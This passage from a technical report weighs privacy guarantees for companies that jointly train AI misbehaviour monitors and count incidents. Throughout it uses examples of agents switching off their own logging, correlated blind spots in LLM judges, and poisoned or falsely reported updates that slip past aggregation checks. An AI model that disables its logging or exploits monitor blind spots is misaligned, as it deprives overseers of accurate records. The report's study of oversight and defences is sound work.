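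A small increase in ε can also raise ν sharply. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that, for some correlations, ε = 0.19 gives ν = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 gives ν = 20. They derive this from the physics of magnets, where a tiny change in temperature or in an outside field can make many particles line up at once.

An assessor can't rule out such losses by checking companies two at a time. Ghosh and Kleinberg construct data in which no two people's records are correlated, yet a great deal still leaks. Suppose the companies in each of 50 pairs differ in some trait if Company A has it, and match if A doesn't. Knowing whether any one other company has the trait doesn't help anyone guess whether A does. But a mechanism that counts the pairs that differ, adds one if A has the trait, and then adds Laplace noise for ε = 0.1 has ν = 5.1. With the same noise on a plain count of companies with the trait, ν would be only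 about 0.5. A federation publishes sums, so such hidden patterns should matter less to it than plain resemblance.

These theorems cover only guarantees with δ = 0. Ghosh and Kleinberg leave the (ε, δ) case open, so their formulas don't apply directly to Gaussian noise. The k/10 rule does apply to Gaussian noise, because it starts from a stated shift in each update and needs no model of how the data arose.

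### Does differential privacy assume independence?

The inventors of differential privacy never promised that it would limit every inference. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) argues for differential privacy by showing that this stronger goal is impossible. Suppose an outsider knows that a company's agents disable their logging twice as often as the federation's average. Publishing the average then reveals the company's rate, even if the company never joined the federation. No useful statistic can be safe against all such background knowledge.

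In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected that this protects less than people expect. As Tschantz and colleagues recount, they argued that a privacy definition should hide the evidence that someone took part, and that a person's record contains all of that evidence only if records are independent. In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice and Charlie, who become friends. Deleting Bob's account and friendships does not remove the link between Alice and Charlie, which exists because of him. In a 2012 paper, they called privacy definitions without assumptions "a myth".

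Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal wrote in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* that differential privacy "implicitly assumes" that records are independent. They used friendships among users of Gowalla, a location-sharing service, to infer people's locations from differentially private answers about those users.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments beneath their post that this was untrue, and that the guarantee still holds when records are correlated. It protects the data that come from a person, not everything that is true about them. From a study that finds smoking harms health, an insurer can learn something about every smoker, including those who took no part, and McSherry doubted that this violates their privacy. Prateek Mittal answered with the example of genetic data, where withdrawing one's own record may not protect a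 secret if a close relative stays in the database. McSherry accepted the example but asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution.

The two sides agree on the mathematics, and Tschantz and colleagues explain their disagreement as one between association and causation. An observer who learns that Company A's agents disable their logging will also revise the probabilities for updates from companies that use the same model. Bounding this association requires assuming either that the companies' data are independent or that the observer already knows all but one company's data. Replacing A's update and leaving everything else unchanged is an intervention, as in a drug trial. Differential privacy limits its effect on the probability of any output to a factor of e^ε, regardless of how the companies' data are related.

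McSherry and Tschantz and colleagues seem to be right about the definition. *Dependent differential privacy for correlated data* (Zhao, Zhang and Poor, 2017) develops an alternative, yet it also describes ordinary differential privacy as hiding the records each user supplies, not the statistical trends they reveal. But the critics are right about a risk in practice. Mittal pointed out that engineers apply differential privacy to networked data without asking which secrets could leak through correlations, so users get less protection than they expect. A company told that "the aggregator can't learn about your agents" would be misled.

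Tschantz and colleagues also show when each view is useful, using the example of a neural network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Someone who declined to take part in a differentially private version of the study would gain almost nothing, because the model would work nearly as well on their photograph anyway. To be safer, they would have to persuade others to stay out too. So the causal figure suits a single participant deciding whether to join, and the associative one suits the participants as a group. In the federation, the relevant figure for a round is μ = 0.1 for a company deciding alone, and μ = 1 if the ten companies that use the same model decide together.

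### Definitions that include the correlation

Kifer and Machanavajjhala answered their own objection with a framework called Pufferfish. A designer lists the secrets to protect, the pairs of secrets an observer must not be able to distinguish, and the plausible ways the data could have arisen. Under each of these possible origins, the output may change the odds between two paired secrets by a factor of at most e^ε. A federation could name "the shared model disables its logging" and "it doesn't" as such a pair. Ordinary differential privacy corresponds to the case where every fact about a record is secret and the observer believes all records are independent.

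Pufferfish defines a privacy goal but not a way to reach it. According to *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016), the main challenge in applying it was a lack of suitable mechanisms.

The simplest practical rule is to treat correlated records as identical. If at most k records are correlated, the designer divides ε by k, which multiplies the Laplace noise by k. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy*, give the example of two family members who are always in the same place at the same time. A count of people at each location then needs noise of scale 2/ε instead of 1/ε. They criticise the rule for adding far too much noise when the correlation is weak.

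Liu and colleagues proposed dependent differential privacy, which adjusts the noise to how strongly records depend on each other. For each pair of records, a dependence coefficient between 0 and 1 measures how much changing one affects the other, and the noise grows with the sum of the coefficients. If a company resembles nine others with a coefficient of 0.3 each, the noise grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, compared with 10 under the simpler rule.

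The weak point is the coefficients, which Liu and colleagues assume the data owner and the attacker both know exactly. Overestimating them preserves the guarantee but reduces accuracy, while underestimating them breaks it. Liu and colleagues also consider only pairwise correlations, so their method misses patterns like the one with Company A and the 50 pairs.

The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* examines two privacy definitions that rely on the attacker having only partial knowledge. Both have undesirable consequences when data are correlated, and the thesis proposes a causal version to deal with this. One of the two, noiseless privacy, relies on other people's data to hide each person's. A federation that publishes exact sums and relies on its members' updates to hide one another has the same problem, because companies that use the same model send updates that confirm the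 shared fact instead of masking it.

An assessor who finds "dependent differential privacy" in a design document should also check the privacy unit, because the same definition can justify less noise as well as more. *Improving Utility for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Correlated Columns using Pufferfish Privacy* (Maughan and Near, 2022) applies the definition to a political survey with 72 questions. Ordinary differential privacy treats a respondent's answers as perfectly correlated and adds up the privacy loss over all the questions. Maughan and Near instead estimate the actual correlations and add only the noise those require, which made the results several times more accurate. However, their guarantee hides a single answer, not whether the respondent took part in the survey.

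Maughan and Near learn the correlations from the survey responses themselves. They warn that the learned model may reveal something about individual respondents, and that privacy can fail unexpectedly if the model doesn't match the true correlations. A federation would find it even harder to estimate its coefficients, because competing companies may not want to say which AI models their products use.

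## Measuring correlation between clients that run learned systems, and correcting for it

A federation can estimate how alike its members' AI models make their updates, even if the members keep their choice of models secret. Because secret sharing hides the real updates, the federation has to make this estimate before training starts, using public test data.

### How a shared model gets into an update

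Learned systems correlate clients most directly when they label the clients' data. Clients in *CATCHFed* (2025) hold mostly unlabelled data, so each labels its data with the current global model and trains on the high-confidence labels. Every client's labels therefore come from the same model. *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (2026), which trains speech recognisers, instead has each client label with its own copy of the model as that copy adapts to local recordings. This worked better, and it presumably also makes the clients' labels less alike.

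A shared model can also generate the training data. In *Synthetic Data Aided Federated Learning Using Foundation Models* (2024), organisations use an image generator to make differentially private imitations of their data and send some of them to a server, which pools the images and distributes them to the organisations. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *WHERE to Generate Matters*, gave 20 clients with very different mixes of photographs one shared generator to fill in the classes they lacked. The spread of the clients' update directions fell by about 85% with 13,437 synthetic images in total, and by 99.2% with 226,783. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing a generator from that of giving every client a balanced dataset.

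In oversight data, correlation between clients is most likely to come from a language model that acts as a judge, reading agent logs and writing the verdicts the monitor learns from. In the toy monitor, the session (3, 0, 5) produced the gradient (−0.6, 0, −1, −0.2) when the verdict was "suspicious" (1). If the judge lets the session pass (0), the gradient is (2.4, 0, 4, 0.8), which points in the opposite direction. After clipping, the two updates are as far apart as any two can be. If ten companies train on such sessions and their judges have the same blind spot, that blind spot can therefore cause the worst case for a shared fact.

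### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, where random picking would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, against 12.7% for random picking. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, whoever made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

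Agreement needs a correction for accuracy, because good models agree when they are both right. Two independent monitors that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of sessions. If they actually match on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the models' probabilities. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, the refined measure is the same as the simple one.

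Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the correlation remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the two models had scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Companies that use the same judge with the same agents are therefore likely to get verdicts that are lenient in the same cases.

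Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a count. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had already labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With g judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

g / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

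which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. Shared difficulty explains little of this. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation dropped to 0.06.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasts. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. All these experiments used models that are now at least a generation old. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that better models resemble each other more, so current models may well be even more alike.

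Some measured similarity is an artefact, though. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models write strikingly similar open-ended answers. The original study compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, and much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some remained after correcting for this. A federation that gives every company the same test logs will have the same problem, so it needs a baseline that accounts for the shared logs.

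### How alike the updates are

Similar mistakes don't necessarily produce similar updates, and the evidence is mixed. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021), updates from clients that trained for several steps were on average almost at right angles to one another, so the length of their average shrank as one over the square root of the number of clients. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, found that updates from a randomly initialised image classifier were also nearly at right angles, but that starting from a pretrained model made them noticeably more alike. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), clients with similarly distributed data sent almost identical updates if they trained for several steps first, whereas single gradients varied widely and often pointed in opposing directions.

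Two experiments come closer to a federation of companies that adapt one pretrained language model. In *Towards Robust and Efficient Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Heterogeneous Clients* (2024), 20 clients trained on newsgroup posts, and each had the same two topics as one other client. The cosine similarity of two clients' updates (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was close to 1 if the clients had the same topics and close to 0 otherwise. The method lets each client choose which parts of the model to update, which probably made the updates of clients with different topics less similar.

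In *What Should Federated LoRA Share?*, Du, He and Feng (2026) compared three clients that adapted the same model with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a layer's weights. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) had reported that clients' A matrices end up similar. Du and colleagues showed that this similarity comes almost entirely from a common starting value. The cosine between clients' final A matrices was 1 when they started from the same A and zero when they started from different ones. B always starts at zero, so its final value is entirely learned. The cosine between clients' final B matrices was 0.22 when they started from the same A and about zero when they didn't.

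Parameters can look unrelated even when the updates have similar effects. Du and colleagues also weighted each client's update by the inputs it acted on. The strongest direction of the weighted updates overlapped by 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, across clients with separate starting points, compared with 0.25 for a random control. In another test, clients with the same task but different subject matter overlapped more than clients with the same subject matter but different tasks. This is relevant to a monitoring federation because its companies all have the same task.

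None of these experiments included clients whose labels came from the same language-model judge or whose logs recorded the same underlying agent. A federation with such clients would have to measure the correlation between them itself.

### Estimating how many companies move together

The measurement could go like this:

1. Each company fills in a form that lists the models its agents run on, the models that label or judge its data, its synthetic data generators, any datasets it bought and any prompt templates it took from elsewhere. The share servers can add up the forms, so everyone learns how many companies use each item but not which ones.
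2. The federation picks a set of public agent logs on which human reviewers have already given verdicts. Each company has its own judge label the logs and computes an update from them, with the clipping bound and the number of local steps it will use in training. It then computes a second update from the human verdicts. The difference between the two is the shift that its judge causes.
3. For each item on the form, the companies that use it add up their shifts. The length of the total, S, is how far the shared item moves the sum.
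4. For the worked example, S/20 is the group's μ for one round, and ten times that is its μ for 100 rounds. Dividing S by 2 gives k, the number of companies that would cause the same movement if each shifted by the maximum and all in the same direction.

Subtracting the second update removes the similarity that comes from all the companies reading the same logs, so the human verdicts serve as the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues call for. To measure the behaviour of agents instead of judges, each company can run its own agent and a reference agent on public tasks and compare the updates from the two sets of logs. How similar the updates are changes as a model trains, so the companies should repeat the test on a few intermediate models.

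The form can miss connections, as the models from Google and Writer show. If the companies send their shifts to a neutral party, that party can also look for groups that nobody listed. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) similarly finds groups of clients from the cosines between their updates. The neutral party computes the dot product of every pair of shifts and puts the results in a 100-by-100 matrix. If λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, no group of g companies can move the sum by more than √(gλ). The shifts come from public logs, but they reveal something about each company's judge, so competitors shouldn't see them.

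Even weak alignment matters in a large group. If g companies each shift by length ℓ and the average cosine between two shifts is ρ, then

S = ℓ√(g(1 + (g − 1)ρ))

Kohli divides by the inner bracket to count independent votes. The table gives μ for one round when every company shifts by the maximum of 2. The middle column uses the cosine of 0.22 from Du and colleagues as an illustration, although they measured it between whole updates, not between shifts.

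| Companies that share the model | μ at ρ = 0 | μ at ρ = 0.22 | μ at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 | 10 |

With 100 companies, a cosine of 0.22 already produces almost half of the worst case.

The result is only an estimate, because a company's private logs may contain incidents unlike anything in the public set, and its shift could then be larger or in a different direction. The only firm bound still assumes that every member of the group shifts by 2 in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends checking measured similarity against a failure that matters. Here, the companies could add some known-bad sessions to the public set and see whether the judges in a group miss the same ones.

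### Why the aggregator can't measure it during training

The aggregator sees only the noisy sum, but Nguyen and colleagues use a measure of similarity that seems to work within that limit. It is the sum of the updates' squared lengths divided by the squared length of their sum, and secure aggregation can supply both totals. For 100 updates of length 1, the squared length of the sum is 100 if they are unrelated, about 2,300 if their average cosine is 0.22, and 10,000 if they are identical.

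In the monitor with 769 parameters, the noise on the sum adds about 307,600 to its squared length, give or take 15,700, so the aggregator can't distinguish identical updates from unrelated ones in one round. If each company adds noise of 0.2 instead of 2, that falls to about 3,080, give or take 160, and a cosine of 0.22 becomes detectable. The aggregator still learns only the average similarity, not which companies' updates are correlated. It could also average the totals of many rounds to reveal a direction that persists, but by then the shared fact has leaked.

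The share servers could compute the similarities on the shares without reconstructing any update. Multiplying two shared numbers takes extra messages between the servers, and comparing 4,950 pairs of companies takes 3.8 million multiplications per round for the small monitor and about five billion for a model with a million parameters. The noise is a worse problem. The companies add it before they share their updates, and the product of two noisy updates has a random error of about 111, while the true value is at most 1. The companies would have to share copies without noise as well, and all the servers together could reconstruct those copies if they colluded. A test on public data avoids this.

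### What the remedies cost

Suppose ten of the 100 companies share a model, and the federation wants the model's habits to be as well hidden as one company's data, with μ = 0.1 per round. For the monitor with 769 parameters, the last column of the table compares the noise on the averaged update with the maximum length of that update.

| Remedy | μ for the shared fact, one round | μ, 100 rounds | Noise relative to longest averaged update |
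|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the group's figure and change nothing | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Ten times the noise from every company | 0.1 | 1 | 55 |
| A cap on the group's total contribution | 0.1 | 1 | 6.1 |
| One company per shared model | 0.105 | 1.05 | 5.8 |

Adding the extra noise reduces accuracy by far the most of any remedy, because all 100 companies must add it even though only ten are correlated. To recover the lost accuracy, the federation would need 10,000 companies, with still only ten in the correlated group.

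A cap has a much smaller downside because nobody adds more noise. Each of the ten companies clips its update to length 0.1 instead of 1, so together they can move the sum by at most 2 and have only as much influence on the monitor as one ordinary member. Their noisy updates also become harder to read, with μ = 0.1 instead of 1 in each round. With a cap, using the measured k of 5.5 instead of the full group size of ten would lower the ratio only from 6.1 to 6.0, so the measurement is mainly useful for finding the groups.

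The federation could instead let only one of the ten take part in each round, perhaps in turn. This loses whatever the other nine saw in that round, which may include the rare incidents that made the federation worthwhile. It is easier to enforce, though, because the share servers can check the participant list but can't tell from random pieces whether a company clipped to 0.1.

These savings disappear if every company belongs to a group. If the 100 companies formed ten groups of ten, a cap would shrink the longest possible sum from 100 to 10, and the noise would be 55 times as long as the signal, the same ratio as with ten times the noise. A company that belongs to several groups, for instance because its agents run on one model and its judge on another, has to use the smallest clipping bound that any of its groups requires.

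Publishing the figure does not reduce accuracy or protect any data, but a company needs it to decide whether to join. Knowing only that μ = 1 for its own data is not enough.

Companies can also try to make their systems less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made language models' answers more diverse. Varying the prompt may not remove a blind spot that comes from training, so the companies would have to repeat the test.

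### Shared facts that need no protection

Some of these facts aren't secret, and hiding them wastes accuracy. If the developer has documented that its model sometimes switches off logging, or if anyone can buy access to the model and find out in an afternoon, the federation's totals add little. After seeing a sum with μ = 1, someone who was 99% sure would typically end up 99.4% sure, while someone who was 50% sure would end up about 62% sure. As in the example from Li and colleagues, the totals can add more when an observer knows less beforehand, so a federation should ask what its least informed competitor could find out without them.

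Some facts about a model can be public while others are private. Which companies use the model may be confidential, as may the model's behaviour under a company's own prompts or after further training on that company's data. An undisclosed fault needs protection until the developer announces it, after which the group can drop its cap.

The companies can't both hide a fact that all 100 of them share and train on it. A cap for a group of 100 would leave noise about 555 times as long as the signal. If every company's logs show that agents which delete their logs are usually misbehaving, the monitor is supposed to learn that.

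## What the guarantee is worth for AI oversight data

An overseer, such as a regulator, a government safety institute or the federation itself, needs to learn some of what the companies know. Noise and secret sharing let it learn facts that many companies share, such as how common a fault is, but hide almost everything that concerns only one company. Their value for oversight therefore depends on what the overseer needs to find out.

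### Four kinds of data, and what to hide in each

| Data | The secret | Who holds it | The unit to hide | The overseer's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Customers' requests, and what the company counts as a good answer | The company that trains the chatbot, or its labelling contractor | One customer or reviewer, and the company's whole contribution | Do reviewers reward a bad habit, such as flattery? |
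| Monitor verdicts | How often the company's agents misbehave, and how | The company that runs the agents | The company's whole contribution | Is a kind of misbehaviour becoming more common? |
| Incident reports | That the incident happened at this company | The company where it happened | Everything the company reports in the period | How many companies have seen this, and which ones? |
| Usage logs | What a person asked a chatbot | The chatbot's provider | Everything one person wrote in the period | What do people use the chatbot for, and how much of that is misuse? |

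A guarantee for single records is too weak in every row, because one reviewer marks thousands of answers, a company may log the same fault forty times, and one person can have hundreds of conversations with a chatbot.

Usage logs differ from the rest because the provider already has them. A provider that publishes statistics about its own users is its own aggregator, so it can add noise once, to the totals, and get the accuracy of central differential privacy. Local noise and secret sharing are useful when several providers want to pool their figures without showing them to each other.

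For incident reports, the overseer can use a sum to learn how many companies have seen a fault, but the protection is meant to hide which companies they are.

### Counting the developers that saw an incident

Suppose an overseer asks 100 developers whether any of their agents switched off its own logging this year, and offers each developer ε = 1. The true answer is yes for three of the developers.

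One option is the spinner from Warner's 1965 survey method, set for ε = 1. Each developer gives its true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. On average 28 developers say yes, 26 of whom saw nothing. The overseer subtracts the 26.9 yeses expected if nobody had seen the fault, then divides by 0.46, the gap between 73% and 27%. The number of yeses typically varies by about 4.4 in either direction by chance, and the division turns that into an error of 9.6 developers. If 33 developers say yes, which is an ordinary result, the estimate is 13 instead of 3.

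The other option is a secure sum. Each developer encodes yes as 1 and no as 0, adds the kind of noise that Chowdhury and Zhou use, and splits the result among the share servers. The developers' noise adds up to a single draw of discrete Laplace noise, and the error is about 1.4 developers. The total is within 2 of the true count 93% of the time, compared with about 18% for the spinner. With 10,000 developers, the spinner's error would grow to 96, while the secure sum's would stay at 1.4.

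Sedimo and colleagues tested this approach on many counts at once, using census data and thousands of simulated clients. The protocol's answers were about as accurate as a trusted curator's and far more accurate than those from local noise, and it finished in under a minute.

The gain in accuracy requires trusting that the share servers won't all collude. A developer's own share of this noise is almost always zero, so if all the servers colluded, they would almost always learn its true answer. The spinner would still give the developer ε = 1 in that case. A developer whose honest answer might end up in a lawsuit could reasonably prefer the spinner, even though it produces a less accurate statistic.

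An overseer will often want to know what kind of incident each developer saw. If each developer picks one code from a list of a million, the obvious method is to send a million numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the chosen code. That takes nearly a megabyte per developer. Chen and colleagues proved that exact counts with perfect secrecy need only on the order of n log d bits from each of n clients choosing among d codes, or about 250 bytes each for 100 developers. Sending the code without secrecy would take 20 bits.

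Trends are harder to measure privately because each repeated question adds to the privacy loss. If the overseer asks every month for a year whether the fault has occurred, hiding all twelve of a developer's answers at a total of ε = 1 takes twelve times as much noise as hiding one answer at the same ε, and each month's count is off by about 17. If each developer instead says yes only in the month when it first sees the fault, changing its whole history alters at most two monthly counts by one each, and the error per month falls to about 2.8.

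### How well an overseer can detect a fault

The ε that protects a developer also limits what the overseer can detect about that developer. Suppose ε = 1 and the overseer raises an alarm when the noisy count is 5 or more. The alarm goes off 0.5% of the time if no developer has seen the fault, 99.8% of the time if ten have, and only 1.3% of the time if one has. No other rule with the same false alarm rate can do better in the last case, because one developer's answer can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, and e × 0.5% is about 1.3%.

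The same reasoning applies to an overseer that watches the noisy sums from the worked example, in which 100 companies train a monitor together. At a false alarm rate α, the best possible test for a difference of μ succeeds with probability

Φ(μ + Φ⁻¹(α))

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability, as before, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. One company's anomaly has μ = 0.1 in one round and 1 over 100 rounds, and a fault that k companies share can reach k times as much. The table gives the success rates at 1% false alarms.

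| Companies with the fault | Found after one round | Found after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 37% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 9.2% | almost always |

These are upper limits because they assume the largest possible shift from every affected company and an overseer that knows the other companies' updates, so a real fault would be harder to find.

A 9.2% success rate is also less useful than it sounds when faults are rare. If a single company has a hidden fault in one federation out of 100, and an overseer runs this test on all 100 federations, about eleven of every twelve alarms will be false.

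An overseer could detect an anomaly more easily from the company's own noisy updates, where it reaches μ = 10 over 100 rounds, but obtaining those updates would require the shares from every server. If one regulator has the legal power to demand all the shares, the secret sharing does not protect against that regulator, so companies should ask who can compel each server's operator to hand over its shares.

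### Matching the method to the task

A noisy sum works well for questions about rates and trends, such as whether agents are switching off their logging more often than last year. It also works well for finding faults that several companies share. If five companies' agents misbehave in the same way because they run on the same model, the federation can detect the fault over a full training run without learning which five companies they are.

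This method does not work well for sharing a single rare incident. The guarantee limits how much any one company can change the finished model, so the summed gradients can reveal little about such an incident, and a monitor trained on them can learn little from it. A company that has seen something new and dangerous would help the others more by sending them a written description with the customer's details removed.

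A total with noise added also cannot replace a report that the law requires. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers of those systems will have a similar duty under Article 73, with a deadline of 15 days in most cases and a shorter one for the most serious incidents. These reports have to identify the provider and the system, which a noisy total does not do.

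The method could be most useful for incidents just below that legal threshold. For example, if an agent tried to switch off its logging and failed, the company may have no duty to tell anyone, and it has some reason not to. It might be willing to answer if the count couldn't be traced to it.

### False answers and poisoned updates

The secrecy protects dishonest companies as well as honest ones. In the count of 100 developers, one developer could send 50 instead of 0 or 1. The overseer would see a total of about 53, and the share servers would see only random pieces.

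In ordinary federated learning, the aggregator can compare updates and drop those that look wrong. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) points out that masking prevents this and so shields poisoned updates.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) presents a strong version of the ordinary defence. The aggregator measures the angle between each update and the sum of all updates, and excludes updates whose angle is too large. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these rules, which readers can check without learning anything else. Under several poisoning attacks, the average loss of accuracy stayed below 4%. But the aggregator has to see every update in plaintext, and the paper deliberately leaves secure aggregation out of scope.

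This filter also can't distinguish a saboteur from a company that has had an incident nobody else has seen, because that company's update will point in an unusual direction too. The published proofs hide which updates the aggregator excluded, so the company might never learn that its incident was not counted.

Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning, because the limit on what one company's updates can reveal also limits how much they can affect the model. In the worked example, μ = 1 over 100 rounds, so if a certain blind spot would appear in 1% of training runs anyway, one company can raise that to at most 9.2%. For ten companies acting together, μ = 10, and they could produce the blind spot in almost every run. These limits hold only if each company clips its updates to length 1, which a saboteur wouldn't do.

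### Proofs about numbers that nobody sees

A client can prove that its hidden input obeys a rule. In Prio, which uses additive shares like those in the worked example, each client attaches a proof that its values lie in an allowed range, and the servers check the proof together without reconstructing the values. If the count required a proof that each answer is 0 or 1, a developer could no longer send 50.

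Prio requires a lot of computation. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026), in *TAPAS*, point out that both of its servers have to process the full vector from every client, and that Prio assumes the servers follow the protocol. In their design, the client sends an encrypted update to a main server and a short key to a helper. The helper adds up the keys and passes on only the total, so the main server can decrypt only the sum of the updates. For vectors of 262,144 numbers, they found their design 93 times as fast as Prio and 17.5 times as fast as Elsa, a later system.

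The strictest version of TAPAS also identifies a server that cheats. In Elsa, an honest server can't tell whether a client sent bad data or another server falsely reported a failed check, which would matter a good deal among competitors. But TAPAS's secrecy depends on lattice problems staying hard, even for quantum computers, whereas additive shares need no such assumption.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses a single server. Each client encrypts its update, splits the key among a committee of other clients, and proves that the update's norm is within an agreed limit. The server discards updates whose proofs fail and still gets the sum of the rest. This takes three rounds of messages regardless of the number of clients, while the best earlier protocol needed 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients.

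The design by Ma and colleagues has limits for a federation of companies. They tested it only up to about 16,000 parameters, where the proofs specific to the design take a client 7 seconds on top of the length checks, and they rule out very large models. A monitor with 769 parameters is well within the tested range. But their settings use a committee of 512 members, more than the 100 companies in the federation. The proof of privacy also assumes that the server follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues argue that stronger claims for earlier systems lacked a security proof covering those systems' input checks.

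The clients could also check update lengths by computing on shares. In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the clients hold shares of one another's updates and jointly compute each update's squared length. The aggregator learns only this squared length and excludes any client whose update has a length outside the allowed interval. Each check takes one multiplication on shares per parameter. With 100 companies, that is 76,900 multiplications per round for the small monitor and 100 million for a model with a million parameters.

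#### Local noise weakens a length check

All these checks apply to what the client submits, which in the worked example is an update with noise already added. For the monitor with 769 parameters, noise of standard deviation 2 has a length of about 55, while the update without noise has a length of at most 1. A check that lets nearly all honest companies through has to allow a length of about 60. A saboteur can leave out the noise and send a false update of length 60, which moves the sum 60 times as far as any honest company's update could. With a million parameters, it could move the sum about 2,000 times as far.

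To close this gap, the company would have to prove separately that its update has a length of at most 1 and that its noise came from the right distribution. Alternatively, the servers could add the noise and prove that they did so correctly. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) provides such proofs for discrete Laplace noise. An earlier method took more than 30 minutes to prove that the noise on one number was correct at ε = 0.001, and *VDDP* generates proofs between 50 and about 4 million times as fast. The proofs also have to cover servers that coordinate their draws, because each server's noise can look right on its own while the total is wrong.

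Such proofs may be more necessary than they seem. Sun and He have also found that someone can weaken the noise by hiding a backdoor in a differential privacy library, and that no outsider can detect it. An assessor who reads the code that draws the noise and finds nothing wrong therefore can't be sure that the noise is sound. But if the servers add the noise instead, a company loses its single-update guarantee, because the servers can see its exact update if they all collude.

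#### A valid lie

Proofs of this kind don't show that an answer is true. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that in their system a malicious client can still misreport its input as long as it stays in the permitted range. A developer that saw an incident can therefore answer 0 and still produce a valid proof. This seems the most likely form of cheating on incident counts, because incidents are embarrassing, so a company has far more reason to hide them than to invent them.

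The overseer can discourage false answers with inspections. Each developer could publish a commitment to its answer, a sealed value that it can't change afterwards. An inspector could then visit a few developers chosen at random, open their commitments and compare the answers with the internal records. The inspector would learn those few answers, so the developers would have to agree to this in advance.

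### Training on preferences together

Companies that pool preference labels would usually train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a reviewer will prefer. They then train their chatbots to produce answers that it scores highly. In the simplest reward model, each answer has a list of features x, its score is w·x, and the probability that the reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is

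p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·(x_A − x_B)))

If the reviewer prefers A, the gradient of the usual error, −ln p, is −(1 − p)(x_A − x_B). Suppose the two features record whether an answer agrees with the user's opinion and whether it cites a source. Answer A agrees with the user and cites no source, so x_A = (1, 0). Answer B does the reverse, so x_B = (0, 1). With w = 0, p is ½, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5) if the reviewer chose A and (0.5, −0.5) if the reviewer chose B. Anyone who sees the gradient can tell from its signs which answer the reviewer chose, and from its values how the two answers differed.

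The same noise and secret sharing can hide this, with the loss of accuracy already worked out for small and large models. Training a reward model with 769 weights on top of a frozen public network is feasible for 100 companies, but training the chatbots' own weights this way is not.

The finished model will reveal what the companies agree on. If most companies' reviewers reward flattery, the first weight becomes positive and every member can see that, which an overseer would welcome. A company whose reviewers have unusual standards, perhaps because its customers are doctors, gets little benefit from the joint model, and the others learn little about its standards.

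An overseer that only wants to know about flattery can skip the reward model. It can write 50 public pairs of answers, one flattering and one plain in each, and ask every company's reviewers to vote on all of them. Changing all of one company's votes moves the 50 totals by a Euclidean distance of √50, or about 7.1, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 7.1 to each total gives μ = 1 for the whole ballot. The average over the 50 totals is then off by about one company in 100. Using public questions also keeps customers' requests out of the process.

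### How providers study usage logs now

Providers have the most experience with usage logs, and the systems they have built protect people in quite different ways.

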